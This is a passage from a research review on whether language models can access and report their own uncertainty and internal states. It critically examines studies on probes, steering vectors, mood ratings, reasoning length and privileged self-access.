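Miao and Ungar also compared the directions for stated confidence and accuracy under different prompts. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt, but it was negative at every layer under the joint prompt, reaching −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort a model puts into a hard problem raises its stated confidence.

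The design doesn't support this explanation. The joint prompt requires the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The confidence-only prompt also ends with "Confidence:", so the next token should be the rating, while the joint prompt ends with instructions on how to format the answer. This difference alone could change what the activations at the last token represent.

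A cosine of −0.63 doesn't show that the model gives higher ratings to problems it is less likely to solve. Only a negative correlation between the ratings and accuracy would show that. In Podolak and Verma's experiments, reasoning at length before answering improved the ratings.

The timing of the request also affects which probability the model is asked to estimate. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a problem, given only the prompt, from the probability that a particular answer is correct, given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Miao and Ungar studied ratings given before the answer, so their results don't contradict the stored evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found after it.

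### Do steering vectors change belief or expression?

To build their steering vectors, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt, ten of which included a note about how confident to be. One note tells the model that it is extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and should rate most problems below 20. Another tells it to trust its reasoning. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75, then averaged the differences over all questions. (Elsewhere the paper describes the contrast as one between the top and bottom quarters of the ratings.)

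Adding these vectors changed the ratings as intended. Llama's average rating on maths problems was 45.3 without steering, 85.8 with the strongest positive steering tested and 18.2 with the strongest negative steering. Vectors from maths problems also worked on trivia, and vectors from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions. But the interventions were large. At full strength, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical activation vector, compared with 6% to 15% in the main experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. It is also puzzling that Llama's average rating on general knowledge questions without steering was 48.5 in one experiment and 18.7 in another.

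Miao and Ungar compare the same question under different notes, which keeps its difficulty constant and the model's chance of solving it roughly constant, so the vector mainly captures the effect of the notes. The main difference between the high and low ratings is the framing of the prompt, although they write that their method controls for it. The vector may therefore represent the model obeying an instruction to sound doubtful, but such a note could also lower the model's own estimate of its chances. According to the paper's appendix, they used the notes only for the steering vectors, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison of the probes.

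Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used a second language model to score how doubtful an answer sounds, instead of asking for a confidence rating. They compared activations for the questions with the most and least hedged answers and found a direction that controlled hedging in three models. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. But the most and least hedged answers came from different questions, so the direction may reflect the questions' difficulty as well as the answers' wording.

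In Llama, the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy averaged 0.34 across the three sets, ranging from 0.05 to 0.59. Semantic entropy is low when a model's answers agree, so a model that always replies "I don't know" sounds very doubtful but has low semantic entropy. This explains part of the mismatch. The correlation was lowest on the set where Llama declined to answer most often, in 42.8% of cases.

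Ji and colleagues then steered the model so that its hedging better matched its semantic entropy. Llama's rate of confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, but refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The direction therefore influences whether the model answers, as well as how it words its answers.

### Steering the rating towards a probe

Miao and Ungar combined their accuracy probe and steering vectors into a method for correcting the model's confidence ratings. The probe estimated the model's accuracy on a question, and they calibrated this estimate with a curve fitted on separate questions. They measured the average rating at each steering strength and used these measurements to choose the strength that should produce a rating matching the calibrated estimate. They applied that strength while the model answered the confidence-only prompt,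 and averaged 50 samples to get the final rating.

| Model (maths problems) | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6 (the paper's summary says four to seven). The comparison uses the share of 50 answers that were correct, so the results aren't directly comparable with ECE for individual answers.

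The researchers produced these gains by reading the model's accuracy signal with a probe and choosing the steering strength that made the model state the probe's estimate. They could have made it state any other number in the same range, so the gains don't show that the model has learned to use the signal. The results show that the probe is informative and that the ratings are easy to control, but anyone who only wants a calibrated number could take it straight from the probe.

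### Components that inflate the rating

Another explanation is that some of the model's components may inflate the rating. Zhao and colleagues found such components at the last step before the model reports its confidence. To find them, the researchers measured the model's preference for high numbers as the average logit of six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30, and compared prompts containing the wrong answer with prompts containing the correct one.

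Each connection between components was scored by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the sensitivity of the preference to the receiver's input, averaged over five steps between the two prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of about 528,000, accounted for most of the preference.

The researchers intervened on the ten components with the highest scores while the model rated its answers. One intervention replaced the components' activity with their average activity on prompts containing the correct answer. The other subtracted part of the average difference in activity between prompts with wrong answers and prompts with correct ones. The table gives ECE on questions about well-known and obscure subjects (PopQA), questions from Google searches (NQOpen) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

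| Model and questions | Before | Activity replaced | Best steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Lowering every rating improves the ECE of an overconfident model without improving discrimination. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores give some indication of discrimination. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the activity gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161, while steering at medium strength gave 0.063 and 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was also the same. The steered ratings must therefore have had higher resolution despite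 their worse ECE.

Platt scaling, a simple correction applied outside the model, had a lower ECE than both interventions in all four comparisons, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. Because this curve only relabels the ratings, a large drop in ECE is weak evidence that a model has gained access to its accuracy signal. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat such methods, and treat the interventions' improvement as further evidence that they found the right components.

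They also replaced Qwen's wrong answers in four ways to test what these components respond to. In their example, Qwen said that Henry Feilden was an architect.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

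All four replacements had nearly the same effect, which is the main evidence that these components hardly respond to correctness. But this result comes from cases selected because the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, the top ten components were all different, so other parts of the model may respond to correctness.

### Does the rating depend on the answer?

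*ADVICE* (2025) attributes overconfidence to "answer-independence", meaning that a model's confidence rating depends little on the answer being rated. Seo, Lim and Kim gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B up to 30 different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible confidence rating. For most pairs of answers, these distributions were very similar. Llama also remained highly confident when padding tokens replaced the answer.

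The evidence suggests that models take some account of the answer when they state their confidence, but too little. Kim and Kang found very low confidence in answers that belonged to unrelated questions, and in the cases Zhao and colleagues selected, the preference for high numbers fell sharply when the answer changed. Seo, Lim and Kim mostly compared answers the model might give to the question, and similar ratings for equally plausible answers aren't necessarily a mistake. Ratings already near the top of the scale also leave little room for differences.

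To make the ratings depend more on the answer, Seo, Lim and Kim fine-tuned the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question. The training minimises

L = L(LM) + max(0, 0.6 − D) + max(0, 1 − (μ₁ − μ₀)) + |1 − (μ₁ + μ₀)|

L(LM) helps preserve the model's ability to answer questions. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the rating distributions for the two answers, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.693. μ₁ and μ₀ are the average ratings of the right and wrong answers, from 0 to 1. The second term pushes the distributions apart, the third favors a higher rating for the right answer, and the last pushes the sum of μ₁ and μ₀ toward 1.

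Training lowered Gemma's ECE on trivia from 0.219 to 0.062 and raised its AUROC from 0.527 to 0.774. On MMLU, which wasn't part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.659. Since AUROC rose, the training did more than lower every rating. The training used letters and digits as ratings, but calibration also improved for words, percentages and decimals.

The models may have learned to report something close to sampling agreement. The training pairs came only from questions that the model normally answered correctly, and the wrong answers came from its less typical responses, so a model could do well by giving high ratings to answers it would usually give and low ratings to others. Making ratings depend more on the answer is also only one way to improve them. ConfTuner, which trains ratings to match correctness without such pairs, gave Gemma a higher AUROC on trivia than ADVICE did (0.827),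 but gave Llama a lower one (0.663 against 0.770).

### Does training improve access or create a new output?

Researchers have also trained models' confidence reports directly on accuracy. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trained models to state their accuracy over several sampled responses as a confidence level, such as "I'm about 90% confident". *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and accurate confidence ratings.

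After such training, the model's stated confidence may draw on a signal the model already had, or on a new predictor that the training created and that happens to agree with that signal. Training a model to report a probe's output would raise the same problem, because either mechanism could closely match the probe on familiar questions.

Yax and colleagues examined what models learn when they predict their own accuracy. They added small trainable modules and a linear output to ten models, and trained them on questions from science, medicine or arithmetic. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on average, although the untrained models had stated a number and the trained ones used the new output. The researchers then compared the predictions with the consistency of each model's answers,

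consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

On arithmetic questions similar to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. On unfamiliar topics, they mostly followed consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different medical topics, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance level, even on questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option.

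The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to other topics. It also persisted when the researchers moved the output to the middle of the network, so it doesn't depend on reading the final answer probabilities. These results fit the idea that training connected the models' reports to a property the models already had. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only on familiar questions, which looks more like learning which topics they are good at.

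But the training modules also left the networks unable to answer questions, so the trained version is closer to a separate estimator built from the model than to a model that answers and reports on itself.

Transfer between tasks is a better test of whether a model can access its internal signal of accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether to answer a question or leave it to someone else. Although the training labels contained no confidence ratings, the model's stated confidence matched the uncertainty of its direct answers better after training. The two tasks may use a shared internal signal, or the model may have learned more generally which questions look difficult. The result comes from a single model.

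Whether training has succeeded also depends on what the report should match. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call an answer faithful if each claim sounds as certain as the model is, which they estimate from the consistency of repeated samples:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Across 16 models, existing methods for calibrating confidence to accuracy did little to improve faithfulness and sometimes reduced it. The two goals can conflict when a model always repeats the same misconception, because a faithful report of its uncertainty is then very confident and therefore poorly calibrated. Better access to the model's own uncertainty can't fix this miscalibration, because the uncertainty itself is misleading.

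An intervention after training could help show whether training connected the model's stated confidence to an existing internal signal or created a new predictor based on the topic or wording of the question. Researchers would first find a direction that tracks accuracy or consistency in the original model, using prompts that don't mention confidence. They would then change the trained model's activations along this direction while keeping the question and answer fixed. The stated confidence should change accordingly if it draws on the existing signal, but much less if it comes from a new predictor. Interventions in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability* changed the model's confidence reports while largely preserving its accuracy. For this test, however, the direction has to be derived from the model's answers, because one derived from its confidence ratings could change the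 stated number without changing the underlying signal.

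## Can the question change the state it asks about?

A request for a confidence rating becomes part of the text the model is working on, and so does any reasoning the model writes before it replies. Either can have three effects. It can disturb a state the model already had, as when someone becomes nervous when asked "Are you nervous?" It can create a state that wasn't there, as when someone works out how sure they are only because someone else asks. Or it can supply words for the report, changing only the number the model gives.

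A question can't alter activations at earlier positions, so it disturbs a state only in the sense that later activations differ from what they would have been without the question. The model can still access the earlier state, but its report doesn't have to use it.

### Reading a mood before and after the question

The most direct evidence comes from ratings of mood. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. They tracked the models' wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive).

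To build the wellbeing probe, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy and again under instructions to be sad, then took the difference between the average activations. They built the other probes the same way. Steering along the probes changed the models' replies as intended. An outside model that compared pairs of replies picked the right one 82% of the time in the median case. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may still measure the mood a reply expresses rather than a state behind it, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

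After each reply, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and added a question such as "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The model had to output only a number. The rating r is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability p(i) that the model assigned to each:

r = Σ i × p(i)

They read the probe before and after this question, and also at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where the user had sent an ordinary message instead. In the table, an association of 0.33 means the rating rises by 0.33 standard deviations when the probe score rises by one.

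| Where the probe is read | Association with the rating (range of averages for the four states) | Variance of the rating explained |
|---|---|---|
| Over the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 | 1.0% |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 | 8.4% |
| At the start of the next reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.5% |

The rating is thus only weakly related to the mood of the preceding reply. Asking how the model had felt while writing that reply barely strengthened the association with the earlier probe score, which still didn't exceed 0.11. Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores fell.

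The rating question also shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the ordinary message. But a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by just as much, and on average in the same direction. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that rating questions shift the state, whatever they ask about.

The answer format could explain much of this shift. All the questions required a single-digit answer, and the instructions for the "bored" side of the interest probe were to keep responses minimal. A model about to write one digit might score as bored, and interest did fall the most on average, by 5.3 standard deviations. Allowing a full-sentence answer to a mood question would show how much of the shift remains.

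The stronger association after the question has a similar weakness. The activations at that token produce the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to write, as the researchers note. The content of the question matters, because the mood rating had almost no association with the probe score after the question about length (0.01 to 0.07). We would expect this result if the mood question created a state related to mood, but also if the probe detected the upcoming rating.

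### How steering can move a report that measures the wrong thing

Steering along the probe for the rated state changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Averaged over the models, the difference in rating between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points. Other directions also moved the ratings, which weakens this evidence. Martorell and Bianchi tested 20 random directions of the same length in two models, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

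The effect also depends on where the researchers steer the model. The table gives the change in LLaMA 3B's rating, in points.

| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probe score of the preceding reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, yet only the focus rating changed noticeably. Steering that starts at the question shows that a rating depends on a direction in the activations at the time of the report, but it can't show that the rating reflects the model's position along that direction before the question.

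The ratings are also not specific to the state being rated. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in 9 of 32 combinations, where random pairing would give about 8. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of their own mood were also associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user's mood as with their ratings of "the assistant". The match between a rating and its own probe did not improve with model size.

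Ratings of different states correlated with each other more than the probe scores did. The ratings may therefore partly reflect a tendency to give high or low numbers in a particular conversation, rather than the states themselves.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning gives a model much more opportunity to create a state than a short question does. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. If it stopped too early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.851 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

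Better answers can't explain all of the gain. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning improved the confidence ratings while accuracy stayed nearly the same.

| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | 51% | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Factual | About 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 | – |
| Mathematical | None | 27% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
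| Mathematical | About 220 tokens | 56% | 0.73 | – |

Semantic entropy comes from ten short answers given without reasoning. Together, these answers use about as many tokens as the reasoning does. Podolak and Verma argue that both methods work by exploring the answers the model might give, and that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to read out.

To test this, Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's reasoning, list the candidate answers and predict which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of this prediction as an uncertainty score. With long reasoning, the score reached an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's own confidence. They take this to mean that the reasoning contains almost the entire confidence signal.

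This goes too far, because the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in ranks unshared. Two scores can separate right from wrong answers equally well while ranking individual answers differently. The reader may also have had an unfair advantage, since the instructions for listing candidates called for both the correct answer and DeepSeek's final answer. These differ only when DeepSeek is wrong, so wrong answers could produce longer lists and higher entropy even if the reasoning showed no doubt.

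The system prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. In the published example, it writes that its confidence is high before giving a rating of 95%. A reader could reconstruct that rating from that text even if DeepSeek had retrieved the estimate from an earlier state and written it down.

### Does reasoning reveal uncertainty or produce the evidence for it?

In the same example, about which town the Fitzwilliam Museum is in, DeepSeek suggests Cambridge, considers Oxford, and rejects it because Oxford has the Ashmolean. All of this comes from what the model learned in training, so in one sense the reasoning reveals something that was already there. But a tendency to come up with Oxford as an alternative is different from a stored estimate of how likely Cambridge is to be right. The model may have had only the tendency and then inferred its confidence from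 the alternatives it had written down, in which case the reasoning created the estimate.

A model that gives poor confidence ratings without reasoning may still have formed an earlier estimate but had poor access to it. Kumaran and colleagues found in other models that a state present before the request affects the rating. The same report could draw on both an earlier estimate and reasoning done after the request.

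Two studies of reasoning models suggest that the written reasoning affects a model's confidence rating but doesn't fully determine it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares ratings of the same partial solutions with and without additional context. On average, models were less confident without it. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a separate pass reads the complete reasoning and rates the answer. The instructions for this pass affected how well the ratings worked, even when the reasoning was the same. If the ratings only summarised the alternatives in the written reasoning, they should not have changed in either case.

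A stricter test is to remove part of the reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) does this for models that process images and text. The researchers cut the reasoning just before or just after an expression of hesitation such as "Let me recheck", keep the final answer fixed and ask for the confidence again. They conclude that verbal confidence is independent of the path the reasoning takes. This counts against the idea that models in general derive their confidence from their reasoning, though DeepSeek may do so when its prompt tells it to.

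Stated confidence may depend on the wording of the reasoning as well as its content. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a regression to relate stated confidence to phrases in the reasoning. In a Llama version of R1, phrases such as "wait perhaps" went with higher confidence, and "calculate" and "total number" with lower confidence. The paper takes this as a sign that phrasing influences confidence more than accurate reasoning does. But different problems call for different phrases, so the regression can't establish that the words affect confidence. Podolak and Verma's added "Wait" may also have affected the ratings. If so, it didn't raise them all, because confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80% as the reasoning got longer.

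*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. This and Podolak and Verma's finding can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because DeepSeek's ratings became much more informative but were still far too high for wrong answers.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning raises the probability that vision-language models assign to their answers, and that this probability is higher the more often the answer has appeared in the reasoning. The paper attributes this to the model's commitment to its own reasoning rather than to better grounds for the answer. Easy questions could explain part of the correlation, since a model may settle on their answers early and repeat them. But if the paper's interpretation is right, writing an answer down raises the confidence measured afterwards.

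### A tool that promises relief

Text that has nothing to do with the model's success can also change its self-reports. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and stated a new requirement each time. With every action, the models also rated their aversiveness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

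The models also had a tool that only returned a message, but it was described as a way to restore a neutral processing state and recommended for moments of strain. In a control condition, the models instead had a status check with a neutral description. The table shows how much the rating changed between the tool call and the next action.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
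| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after models used the relief tool, although no model ever completed the task. The models chose when to use the tools, so some of the drop may only be a return from an unusually high rating. Szeider points to the neutral tool as a control for this, but only the relief tool's description invited use at moments of strain. The ratings over whole sessions are better evidence. In all four models, they rose less from early to late in the session with the relief tool than with the neutral one. In Grok, for example, they rose by 1.26 points instead of 2.78.

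In another version, Szeider kept the description but made the tool's response plainer, and the effect was just as large. But the description was in the prompt from the start, so its presence alone can't explain a drop that came after the tool call. The models apparently had to call the tool before the description's promise affected them.

Szeider gives two interpretations. The models' state may not have changed, in which case they wrote what fitted the story and their reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed their state, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and the reports were accurate. Szeider stresses that we can't tell which interpretation is right from behaviour alone, and that in either case we can't use the ratings to judge progress on the task.

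However, the models' instructions were about strain, which doesn't have to follow progress. A lower rating contradicts the instructions only in a version where the models were told to base their ratings on task outcomes alone and ignore the tool's language. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly in this version. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

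### Which observations would separate the three effects?

Researchers can't tell the three apart from the rating alone, because each can change it by the same amount. They also need to measure the state independently of the report and track what the model does afterwards.

| Effect of the question or added text | Separate measure of the state | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbs a state | Present without it, but different with it | Changes with the state |
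| Creates a state | Absent without it and present with it | Changes if the model uses the new state |
| Supplies words | The same with and without it | The same apart from the report |

Martorell and Bianchi removed each rating question before the conversation continued, so their results don't show whether it had a lasting effect. To test this, researchers could leave the question in some copies of a conversation and compare the next replies with those in copies where it was removed. If the replies and their probe scores stayed the same, the shift at the moment of the report would look more like preparation for writing a digit than a change of mood. For the relief tool, researchers could measure whether models persist with the task longer after using it and, in open-weight models, whether a probe that doesn't rely on ratings detects the change.

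When a model reasons before rating its confidence, it may or may not have had an estimate beforehand. To test this, researchers could take a question the model always answers the same way and insert reasoning that weighs several answers. If its confidence drops, the model is inferring confidence from the text. They could then keep the reasoning fixed and change the activations at the end of the question. If the rating changes, that would show that the model's state before the reasoning contributes too.

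### From mood to uncertainty

The results on mood don't carry over directly to confidence. In the most important experiment, changing activations before the question barely affected most mood ratings in LLaMA 3B, but similar changes did affect confidence ratings in Gemma. Martorell and Bianchi draw the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues found that answer probabilities in instruction-tuned models stayed stable after they removed the confidence request. This is evidence against one kind of disturbance, but it doesn't rule out changes in a separate evaluation of the answer.

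The difference may arise partly because a confidence rating is about a particular answer at a known place in the text, while a mood rating is not. Studies of confidence also need to measure the state both before the request and at the moment of the report. The lack of specificity is another warning, because a confidence rating could track how easily the model writes about a subject more closely than how likely its answer is to be right.

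Uncertainty has the advantage that researchers can check the answers. Szeider suggests testing a "confidence boost" tool that does nothing. If an already overconfident model gave higher ratings after using the tool while its accuracy stayed the same, its ratings would be less reliable, whether or not its internal state had changed. To test whether the tool affected more than the ratings, the experiment could also let the model pass on questions for a fixed payoff. If the model passed as often as before, the tool probably changed only what it reported. If it passed less often, the tool changed something the decision depends on, which could be the model's uncertainty or its willingness to take a risk.

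## Does a model know its own uncertainty better than an observer could?

A model's confidence rating can help predict whether its answer is correct just because hard questions look hard. Anyone who reads the question can notice that, so asking the model would add little. The rating is more useful if the model has privileged access to its uncertainty, meaning it can use information about itself that an observer with the same external evidence lacks. To test this, researchers give an observer the same question and answer, along with any reasoning the model wrote, and check whether the model's own report predicts its success better than the observer does.

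The fairest comparison is with an observer model of similar ability, because a difference in knowledge can determine the result whether or not the model has private information about its uncertainty. An observer with more knowledge can recognise wrong answers itself and may judge the model's answers better than the model does, while one with much less may judge them worse.

### A model that guesses its own temperature

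The need for an observer is easy to see in the case of sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a low temperature T, the top token gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature spreads it more evenly.

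Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. They count a correct judgement as introspection under a "lightweight" definition, which requires that a description of an internal state be accurate and caused by that state.

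In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

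In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than other models that read the same prompt and sentence.

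This undermines the elephant test but is only weak evidence about confidence. No model did better than guessing, so the comparison could hardly reveal an advantage. Temperature also differs from uncertainty about an answer, which arises in the network itself. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only from the tokens that come back as input.

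An observer can gauge a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and seeing how well the answers agree. If a single rating from the model worked equally well, Song and colleagues would count it as introspection because it takes less effort, even though the observer could get the same information by asking repeatedly.

### A model's own activations against those of its peers

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to probes instead of self-reports, checking whether a model's activations contain information about its success that other models' activations lack. If they don't, the model probably has little private information on which to base its confidence reports.

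Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered questions from three datasets that test factual recall and two that test mathematics. For each model, the researchers trained several logistic regressions to predict whether its answer would be correct. One used the model's own activations at the end of the question. The others used the activations of the other two models, or of an embedding model, as they read the same question. The measure of privileged access is

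gap = AUROC(own activations) − AUROC(best outside activations)

On the full test sets, the gap mostly disappeared. Gemma's activations still predicted its success on factual questions slightly better than the other models' activations did. But they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they may simply represent the questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If a probe of Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's results perfectly, and Llama had the same result as Gemma on 80 of 100 questions, the probe would predict Llama's result correctly 80 times without any information about Llama. The researchers therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right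 and the other got wrong, though they still trained them on all questions.

On these disagreements, all three models showed a significant gap on all three factual datasets but no significant gap on mathematics. The table comes from a later version of the analysis, which added the larger Qwen3-32B as a model to predict and as an outside observer. The factual columns show the published gaps averaged over the three datasets.

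| Model whose success is predicted | All factual questions | Factual disagreements | Factual disagreements, best layer | Disagreements on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.019 | +0.027 | +0.057 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.003 | +0.023 | +0.046 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.007 | +0.015 | +0.034 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.012 | +0.021 | −0.009 |

The figures are averages over layers, except in the best-layer column. On GSM1K, the other mathematical dataset, outside activations did better than the models' own at most depths.

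The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share = gap / (1 − AUROC(best outside activations))

For Gemma on trivia questions, the gap was 0.034 and the share was 6.8%. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe, which is no better than chance, and about 0.53 for the probe of Gemma itself, which is only slightly better.

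Testing on disagreements also handicaps the outside probe. Any signal it detects about its own model's success is now misleading, because the two models had opposite results. Ashuach and colleagues consider a different explanation, that disagreements are harder questions. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes suffered more. The handicap would also hurt the outside probes more, so this reply doesn't rule it out.

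The gap is still evidence that the activations contain information specific to each model, because probes that detected only features of the question should do about equally well on disagreements. It doesn't show that a peer would be noticeably worse at predicting a model's errors in ordinary use, and the full test sets are a better guide to that.

The advantage on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the models' layers and grew with depth. This fits the idea that the private information is about whether a model has retrieved a fact. Success on math problems may depend more on the structure of the problem, which is available to every model.

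In another experiment, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, and the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Unlike a bag-of-words baseline, these probes still used the model's own activations, so part of what they detected could be private to the model, such as how much it had stored about an obscure river, which may differ from one model to another.

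### The delegation game

A model may have private information about its uncertainty without using it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models use such information, with a method from research on animals, which can't rate their confidence but can decline a test when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or leaves it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those and answer the others, especially if the teammate is good.

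To find out which questions a model could answer, Ackerman had it take the same test beforehand without a teammate. The analysis then asks whether the decision to answer (x) correlates with being right in that earlier test (y) once the apparent difficulty of the question (z) is held constant. With a single measure of difficulty, this partial correlation is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

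If a model keeps only the questions that look easy, and these are the ones it tends to get right, the partial correlation is close to zero. Ackerman controlled for the topic, the length of the question, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

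Across 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Many correlations were statistically significant, but few models had significant correlations on all four sets. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, gives a maximum of 0.32 without controls for difficulty. If a model can answer half the questions and keeps half of them, a correlation of 0.32 means it keeps 66% of those it can answer and 34% of those it can't.

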